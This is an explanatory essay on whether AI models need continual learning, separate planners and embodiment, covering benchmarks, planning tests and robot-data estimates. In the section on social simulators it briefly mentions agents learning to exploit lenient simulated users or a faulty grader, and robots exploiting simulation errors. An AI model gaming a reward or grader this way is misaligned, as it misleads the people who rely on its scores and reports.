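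Most of these studies compare only two or three methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of the eight change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. Four others train the weights, and the last two store compressed context in small added components or temporary weight changes.

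To test new domains, the researchers gave the model 500 examples each of tool use, financial questions and biology, one subject after another. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The researchers call it SDFT, the name of the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, but they used the model from the previous stage as the teacher and gave it no demonstrations. Their version mainly kept the new model close to the old one, so its success is only weak evidence about the original method. GEPA's score on the financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell most of the way back after GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology. In practice, a developer can easily avoid that sort of forgetting by saving the financial instructions and reusing them.

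For changing facts, the researchers used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and also tested it on facts that hadn't. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24 out of 1, but it may have had an advantage because it chose its instructions by how well they scored on validation questions of the same kind. SDFT seemed to do serious harm, since its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

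Messy data probably caused most of that harm, since many of the "changed" facts were only formatting edits. When the researchers kept just the real changes and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of the unchanged facts, but it also taught the model almost nothing new. GRPO and the study's version of SDPO did best, reaching about 0.22 by the last snapshot, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Looking up the current page would work far better.

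In a third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%, while GRPO got worse because the rewards were noisy. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one future year was left. Random guessing would score at least 62% on 50 reports about 6% of the time.

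The last test, the closest to office work, used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

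No remedy worked best in every case. Notes and rewritten instructions took effect fastest, training the weights was better for building up several skills, and GRPO worked best when facts changed but poorly when rewards were unreliable. Apart from the Gmail playbook result, these findings all come from one small model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering, so the ranking could easily differ for a leading model.

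Remembering a new fact is also only part of using it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench, which tests this with news events, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. It has six kinds of question. If a company raised its Lisbon allowance, for example, an agent might have to:

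- state the new allowance
- stop using the old one
- understand "the rate we changed after the audit"
- work out the total for a three-day trip
- bring up the new rate when someone books a flight to Lisbon
- admit that it doesn't know the rate for Madrid

Systems that look information up and systems that train on it both showed systematic failures on the benchmark. An agent with a perfect record of the new allowance could still fail to recall it when someone books the flight, and storing more records won't fix that.

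### Is a breakthrough necessary?

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later.

The best argument on this side is that much of what makes an employee valuable can't be written down. Patel asks us to imagine teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write notes on what went wrong, and hand them to the next student, who has never played. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes get. Something similar may have happened at Epoch AI, where Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

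Updating the weights is also difficult, because one workplace supplies very little data. Patel's example of a product that does learn after release is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. It learns from over 400 million requests a day, but they all teach it the same skill, predicting which edits people will accept. Forty employees filing claims in ExpenseFlow will never produce nearly that much data. A model would have to learn from their corrections about as efficiently as people do, and current training methods don't make that possible.

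Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google's Nested Learning, a much-discussed design whose largest version had 1.3 billion parameters, changes some weights quickly and others slowly. Liu thought it probably just made models "forget a little bit less".

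Others expect ordinary improvements to be enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither explained how in these remarks, but the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

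Notes can be a practical substitute for lasting memory. Most of what an agent needs to know about expense claims, for example, is rules, names and places to click, which all fit in notes. Suppose an agent has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 100 tokens per task and leaves the details in searchable files, that will take 500 days. By then its developer will have released a better model, which can read the old notes and shorten them. Developers can also train models to write good notes by giving the notes to a fresh copy of the model and scoring how well that copy does the next task.

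The two sides have moved closer together. By June 2026, Patel no longer thought network design was the main obstacle. Patel imagined an agent at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves of the result, trains what it learned into the shared weights, perhaps by self-distillation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also takes seriously the possibility that notes, retrieval and occasional training would together be enough, and the remaining obstacles are mostly cost and engineering. But it expresses doubt that current models learn cumulatively, the way a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster.

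The optimists are probably right that notes are enough for rules and facts. There is still no good evidence that notes are enough for skills like judging a chart. The experiments that train skills into a model's weights one after another have used small models and given conflicting results.

### The forecast for 2026

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction has not strictly come true. No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights as it works for each customer. They have instead released better external memory, such as the notes that GPT-6 Astra keeps in Codex.

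People can disagree about what counts as "satisfying". A programmer may be satisfied with an agent that remembers how a project is organised, but an employer who wants the agent to get better at its job over six months, as a person would, still has to wait for the next model.

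## Do models need a separate planner?

An agent with perfect notes could still submit an expense claim before reading the email that changes it. Avoiding that mistake takes planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Most of the evidence available until late 2024, which suggested that language models couldn't plan reliably, is now out of date. Some researchers had concluded from it that models would always need outside help.

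### Four blocks on a table

Researchers often test planning with toy blocks. In an example from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), block 3 sits on block 1, which sits on block 4, and block 2 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Four moves are enough:

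1. Put block 3 on the table.
2. Put block 1 on the table.
3. Put block 2 on block 4.
4. Put block 3 back on block 1.

Block 3 starts in the right place, but a planner has to move it to reach the other goal, so a planner that left finished goals alone would get stuck.

A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, can solve this problem very quickly. But it needs a formal description of the objects, the starting position, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. Researchers usually write this description in a language called PDDL. Because the description is exact, a second program can check a plan by following it step by step.

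### The case that language models can't plan

*PlanBench* (2022) used problems like this to test language models, and even GPT-4 failed most of its block-stacking tests. The best-known part has 600 problems that involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses the same problems but disguises the names, so that familiar words such as "stack" no longer give clues.

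*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none reached 5% on the same problems with disguised names. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

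The disguise makes no difference to a planner, which works only with the rules. This point is central to *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which argues that language models retrieve something resembling a plan from their training text. The paper also points out that a model spends a constant amount of time on each token, while a hard planning problem can require a very long search.

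They thought more optimistic researchers were confusing general knowledge about plans with plans that work. A model can write a sensible list of steps for a wedding, but nobody checks whether the list would work exactly as written. Similarly, "collect the receipts, fill in the form, submit it" is good advice about expense claims, but it omits checking for new emails before submitting.

Kambhampati and colleagues also doubted that models could correct themselves. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected correct ones.

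The results with disguised names are good evidence that these models relied heavily on familiar words. The argument about constant time is weaker, because a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder problem, and later models do this.

### How errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had a more general objection. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

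P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides described the compounding of errors over many steps as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If each step is 99% accurate, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it. Every step has the same chance of error, the errors are independent, and nothing can repair them. Miranda suggests replacing the last assumption with a model that can get back on course. If r is the chance of noticing and undoing an error at each later step, then:

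P(on course after n steps) = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

When r is zero, this gives LeCun's 37%. With a 10% chance of recovery at each step, the figure is 91% after both 100 and 1,000 steps, so even a modest ability to correct mistakes stops the decline.

Miranda reports no measurements of r, which surely varies between tasks. A model can rewrite a faulty program after a test fails, but it may not be able to withdraw a submitted expense claim. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a newer mathematical version of LeCun's argument, which assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for a list of moves that a grader follows in order, but not for an agent that can revise a draft.

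In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) question the first assumption instead. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and argue that errors on the rest do little damage. But concentrating the errors doesn't help by itself. If 9 key tokens in every 100 share all the risk, each has an 11% chance of error, and the chance of getting all nine right is about 35%. Long answers become more reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but a constant share of 9% would count against this.

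*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how errors accumulate when no planning is necessary. The researchers gave models a list that matched words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns.

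Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models could see their own mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Bigger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a version where the model had to add up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If the errors were independent, that would mean roughly one mistake per 10,000 steps.

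LeCun was right that small errors matter, but the same arithmetic makes small improvements very valuable. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the longest task a model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that the argument about compounding errors covers only part of the concern about planning, since a model could carry out every step perfectly and still have chosen the wrong steps.

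### A model that suggests and a program that checks

Kambhampati and colleagues still wanted to use language models. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which the model suggests a plan and outside programs, called critics, check it. If a critic finds a fault, a controller sends the criticism back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or the system runs out of attempts.

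*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) used four critics to check plans for 1,600 trips to three to ten cities. One checked the format, and the others checked that each stay had the right length, that the flights existed, and that the traveller was in the right city for each event. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 39.4% to 47%. On a different travel test, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) allowed up to ten rounds of criticism. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored only 0.7% on that test with the best existing prompts, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that the critics raised performance about sixfold.

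With feedback from a checker, the model solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, about GPT-4's rate, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems. The lower figure suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems despite the feedback. With disguised names, it solved only about 10%. Rejecting bad plans can't help much if the model never suggests a good one.

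The method's main advantage is that it rejects any plan that breaks a rule the critics check. Someone has to write those rules, though language models can help. An expense system could easily refuse a claim with a missing receipt, but it would miss the new email unless someone had thought to add a check for one.

A developer can also have the language model write a formal description of the problem and leave the planning to a classical planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test of this skill on problems with increasing numbers of objects. The test uses a planner to check that the descriptions run. This check is useful, but a description can run and still be wrong. If the model leaves out a company rule, for example, the planner may return a plan that fits the description but breaks the rule.

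### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out long private reasoning before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the details of the model's training, but Valmeekam and colleagues thought it probably included reinforcement learning on this kind of reasoning. They tested o1-preview on PlanBench within a week of its release.

| Test | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
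|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, 3–5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random letters for names | 0% | 37.3% |
| Ordinary names, 6–20 blocks | Not reported | 23.6% |

The model achieved this huge improvement without an outside checker, but it did much worse on longer problems. Given 100 problems with no solution, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with less than $2 for GPT-4.

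In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models had a more basic weakness. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves. With about eight disks, which need 255, the models began to fail completely. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

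The paper attracted a lot of criticism. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain combinations being left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution, but the models had still lost marks for not finding one. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi answers wouldn't fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 15 disks would need some 330,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models usually got it right, though there were only a few trials.

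Apple's researchers removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi problems but kept their main conclusion. The output limit can't explain a failure with eight disks, because the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens and the first mistake usually came around move 40. They also objected that the standard program for the puzzle is probably in the training data, so writing it doesn't show that a model can work out the moves.

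Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did even worse, and often moved the same disks back and forth. But the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, the model could handle 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

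In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the models probably had difficulty carrying out the plan, as Sinha and colleagues argue. Apple's researchers also gave the models the full method in the prompt, which is what a planner would have supplied, and the models still failed at about the same point. The Hanoi result therefore doesn't show that they needed a separate planner.

River Crossing is better evidence of a weakness in planning, because the models often failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Apple's researchers suggested that larger versions of River Crossing might be rare on the web. If so, missing data could have caused the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used the same two-person boat, so a permanent limit is unlikely.

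### Planning tests catch up with the planners

Far harder tests have since replaced those from PlanBench. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced 360 new problems in eight areas, including block stacking, transport and manoeuvring boxes through a maze. Some had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The latest results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

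| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu won one of the main contests at the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini beat it on problems with ordinary names and almost equalled it on problems without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only retrieve familiar plans.

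In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so it may have remembered some useful methods. But it never recognised the other four, and its total fell by seven problems in each group, so recognition can't explain much of the result.

GPT-5 also produced a correct plan with 1,729 steps. A system that was 99% accurate at each step and never corrected a mistake would have about a 1 in 35 million chance of doing that.

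Classical planners still have important advantages. They did about twice as well as Gemini at planning routes for planetary rovers, and they remain much better at finding the shortest possible plan. They often need only seconds on one ordinary processor, while a language model needs a large cluster of chips. A classical planner would be the sensible choice for a company that schedules thousands of similar deliveries a day.

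Models are also still worse at office work than at formal puzzles. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often missed information that arrived mid-task. The prompt for a formal puzzle contains all the rules and the starting position, but an agent filing expenses has to discover the rules as it works, and its first plan may be out of date by the time it reaches the form.

Researchers could test whether planning is the problem by repeating Sinha and colleagues' approach in the expense portal. They would give one copy of an agent a correct list of steps, including when to check for new emails, and let another copy write its own. If both failed equally often, a better planner wouldn't help.

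### Practice inside a learned simulator

Some researchers want a different kind of planner, one that uses a world model to predict the result of each action. A system can learn a world model from records of earlier actions and their results. It can then try out thousands of actions in the model without taking them in the real world.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own predictions. It first trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, until it could predict what the screen would show next. Then, within those predictions, one part of the system chose actions and another estimated how well they would turn out. Reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to good predicted results, using labels in the recordings that marked which events to reward.

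Dreamer 4 was the first system to get diamonds using only recorded data, with no practice in the real game. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times more data. It also learned most of the effects of the controls when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video included the players' actions. This matters because video is much easier to find without a record of every key press.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, uses its world model during play as well as during training. Before each move, it selects a few possible actions, simulates what might follow, and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. It also relearns from old experience using its improved model. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. Its mean score was 2.43 times the baseline because it did extremely well on some games. It did badly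 on some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time.

Both systems need less real experience because they use more computation. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would count those games when comparing AlphaZero with a person, even if nearly all of them could have happened "in its head". But for a developer who is short of data, imagined practice is valuable however much of it there is.

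### Why there is no simulator for office life

Nobody has built a world model that covers close to the range of tasks people give to language models. Minecraft is easier to model because its rules are fixed, the screen shows most of what matters, and thousands of hours of play are available. Waymo and Tesla can train driving software in learned simulators because their cars have recorded so much driving.

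Office work has few records of this kind. To learn what happens when someone submits an unusual expense claim, a simulator would need many examples of such claims and the responses to them. The response might depend on a conversation in the corridor or on whether the manager has already spent the travel budget, and neither would appear on the screen. The response may also arrive three weeks later, and predicting every screen until then would be very slow.

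For some computer work, an agent has no reason to predict the result of running a program, because actually running it is more accurate and often takes less compute. That is probably one reason AI companies have concentrated on coding and mathematics, where RLVR can reward a model based on an actual check of its output.

Social tasks are harder still. A language model can play a customer or a manager, and small agents have already learned to ask for missing details by practising with simulated users. But a simulated manager may accept excuses that a real one wouldn't, and an agent that practised with it would learn to make those excuses, just as a model learns to exploit a faulty grader.

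### Planner, training or checker?

The evidence now favours more training over a separate planner for improving language models' planning. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems and GPT-5 solved 205, both without the outside planning program that once seemed necessary. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the jump, but the companies don't publish enough to rule out changes in the models' design, and the newer models also use far more computation per answer.

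A checking program is worth having even for a model that plans well. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker would have had no guarantee that any particular plan was correct. Checks are most useful just before an irreversible action, such as submitting a claim or paying a bill.

A separate planner makes sense when the rules are exact and the user needs the cheapest route or a guarantee. A language model can then call the planner as a tool. Learned simulators are more promising for games and physical movement, where recordings are plentiful and a mistake in the real world can be expensive. For office work, the case for a separate planner is weak until someone shows that agents fail because they choose the wrong steps.

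## Does a model need a body, or only data from one?

A language model can explain how to smooth out a crumpled receipt, but it needs a robot to do it. People who think that models need bodies may be making either of two claims. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists believe that a system can't understand what "crumpled" means unless it has senses and can act. Many roboticists make the more practical claim that text leaves out what a robot must learn to flatten thin paper without tearing it. These claims are independent, because a system could have either the understanding or the skill without the other.

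### The case for senses and action

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a well-known version of the first argument in 1990. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and thought that some words must get their meaning directly from the senses. Other words can then build on those. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from one sentence what a zebra is.

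In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two castaways send each other. The octopus handles small talk well, but when one castaway is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful reply because it knows nothing about sticks or bears. Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects words to something outside language, so a system trained only on text can't learn it.

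Current models easily answer questions like the castaway's. That counts against the prediction about the octopus, but it doesn't affect the definition of meaning. If understanding requires a link to real sticks and bears, no written answer can prove that a system understands. But then we can also conclude very little from the argument about which skills a model can learn.

Other supporters of embodiment place more emphasis on action. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and argued that the world is its own best model. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move around than to get from those animals to language, so Brooks concluded that seeing and moving were the hard part. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying that language "is not related to the hard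 problems of robotics in any way."

Supporters of this view often cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out its paws when a surface came near. The other hadn't been able to connect what it saw with its own movements. It caught up after about two days of walking freely in the light.

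### What blind and deafblind people know

Blind people mostly have little difficulty with words about seeing, which suggests that people don't need sight to understand them. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child who used "look" to mean exploring something by hand, as distinct from merely touching it. In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, and agreed least about colour. Sighted people mention colour most when they describe animals, so the blind participants can't simply have memorised descriptions. They probably inferred a lot from the kind of animal each one was.

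Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words spelled into her palm, and graduated from college in 1904.

These cases are good evidence that no single sense is essential, and that language can supply a lot of what a missing sense would have. They don't show that a mind could manage with no senses. Keller could still touch, smell, taste and move. She described first grasping that things have names while water ran over one hand and a teacher spelled "water" into the other. This fits Harnad's theory well, since a few words grounded in touch could support the rest. Nobody has learned language with no senses, so human cases can't settle whether text alone would be enough.

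Comparisons between language models and people suggest that text leaves something out. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues had both rate thousands of words on qualities such as how emotional they are or how strongly they involve the hands. The models' ratings were closest to people's on abstract qualities, less close on sensory ones and furthest away on those related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. They improved through added data, without having eyes or a body. But similar ratings are only a rough sign of similar understanding.

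Knowing about something is also different from being able to act on it. In 2011 Held and colleagues tested five young people in India who had been blind from birth until surgery gave them sight. They could tell simple shapes apart by sight alone or by touch alone, but were little better than chance at picking out by eye a shape they had just felt. Those the researchers could retest had improved greatly within days. They needed experience to learn this particular skill, though not much, and robots seem to need far more.

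### How a robot learns from an operator

To record a demonstration, an operator moves the robot by remote control (teleoperation). Cameras film the scene while a computer logs the position of every motor, so the recording pairs the images at each moment with the robot's movements. The kitten in the basket never had that pairing, and ordinary video doesn't provide it either.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers used such recordings in 2023. They took a language model that could already process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. It takes in a written instruction and a camera image, and its output is a series of numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Training works much as it does for text, except that the model predicts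 movements:

loss = −Σ log P(operator's movement | camera image, instruction)

The sum covers every recorded moment. Suppose the operator moved the gripper two centimetres left to pin down a corner of the receipt. If the model gave that movement a probability of 10%, the loss for that moment is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.2. The model can already recognize a receipt, so it mainly has to learn how to move from the demonstrations.

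A skilled operator rarely lets the paper slip, so the recordings may not show how to recover when it does. A small error can then put the robot in a situation its training never covered. Operators can fix this by making mistakes on purpose and recording how they correct them.

Robots that seem to need another sense sometimes only need more demonstrations. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of robot challenges said he had expected that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence taught its robots to do both using only cameras and more demonstrations.

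### The 100,000-year estimate

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates the size of that shortage. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators collected in under a year. At that rate, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

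Goldberg takes the reading time from a post by a researcher at Physical Intelligence. As a rough check, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 come to about 11 trillion words, and someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would finish them in just under 90,000 years.

The forecast is much weaker than the measurement, because collection can speed up. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. 10,000 robots working eight hours a day could also collect that much in 30 years. Operators would spend 877 million hours on the work, which at $20 an hour would cost $17.5 billion in wages. Some technology companies could afford that.

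The estimate also assumes that a robot model needs as much data as a language model. RT-2 started from a model that had already learned from text and images, so it didn't have to learn about the world from robot recordings alone. But an hour of robot data may teach a model less than an hour of reading, because recordings of one repeated task, such as folding the same towel, vary far less than text does.

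Goldberg doesn't claim that robots will take that long. Goldberg expects models trained on enough data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and thinks the quickest way to get the data is to put less capable robots to work now. These would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as software that calculates a safe path for an arm, and would record data while earning money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is 22 times as much data as in the dataset behind the estimate, but nearly all of it shows one kind of task, so it adds little variety.

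The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Each of the three has a company that would benefit if he were right.

### Human video and simulation

People have already filmed themselves doing almost every household task, but the videos show human hands, and a robot needs to know how to move its own motors. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project from August 2026 that turned roughly 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of data in a format robots can use. Software converted the person's movements into movements for a robot's body, added robot arms to the footage and filtered out poor results. The developers then combined this data with real robot demonstrations.

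Each hour of video became more than nine hours of training data, but the conversion can't add a task that nobody filmed. Goldberg also warns that exact three-dimensional movements are extremely hard to recover from flat video. A millimetre of error hardly matters when a robot reaches for a towel, but it can matter a great deal when the robot pinches the edge of a receipt.

The table converts several of these datasets into years of nonstop recording, reading or viewing.

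| Data | Years | Records a robot's movements? |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video in the August project | 0.2 | No |
| The same video after conversion | 2 | Estimated from the video |
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 1 | Yes |
| Ambi's package sorting | 22 | Yes |
| Human video used by the company Dyna | More than 110 | No |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 | No |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 100,000 | No |

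Processing so much video is a large engineering job in itself. Lorica reports that Dyna had to increase its capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of video a week, which cut the time needed to process a million hours from well over a year to just over two weeks.

Simulation can produce both images and exact movements without an operator. Goldberg says it works well for flying, walking and backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Whether a grip holds depends on tiny changes in friction and on how surfaces bend, which are very hard to measure or model. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice, varying friction and other properties at random so the skill would carry over to a physical hand. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time.

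Coding agents can now build the simulations. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, summarises work by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues, whose agents write the simulated scene and the rules for scoring an attempt. If an arm keeps failing to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the shape of the box or the scoring and try again, with no human demonstrations. This makes practice much easier to set up, but it doesn't make the physics more accurate, so a robot may learn to exploit a mistake in the simulated friction.

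A scene built from measurements should be more accurate than an invented one. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes an experiment in which Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. The model worked out the camera positions and physical properties, then rebuilt the scene in a simulator where the robot's movements could be replayed.

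None of these sources is good enough alone. Video offers the most variety, simulation is the cheapest source of walking data, and teleoperation is still the most reliable way to record precise contact with real objects. Google DeepMind used all three to train its Gemini Robotics 2 model, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

### Variety matters more than hours

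Researchers have measured how robot skill grows with data, though mostly on simple tasks. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and tested the trained robots in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, so each doubling removed a similar proportion of the remaining shortfall. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new places.

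Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with π0.5, a model for tidying kitchens and bedrooms. Once its training data covered about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home.

These results suggest that the 100,000-year figure is a poor guide to what a robot needs. If four people spent a four-hour afternoon collecting data for each skill, they would gather 16 hours per skill, or about 18 years for 10,000 skills. Hard skills such as folding shirts surely need much more than that, and nobody has shown that the power law holds for them. But 22 years of data from thousands of kitchens would probably teach a household robot far more than 22 years of data from sorting packages.

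### Language models start to control robots

Until 2026, language models mostly gave robots high-level instructions and left the movements to other software. Anthropic tested several ways of connecting its models to robots before GPT-6 Astra came out. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. So the failures can't all have come from a lack of knowledge about the task.

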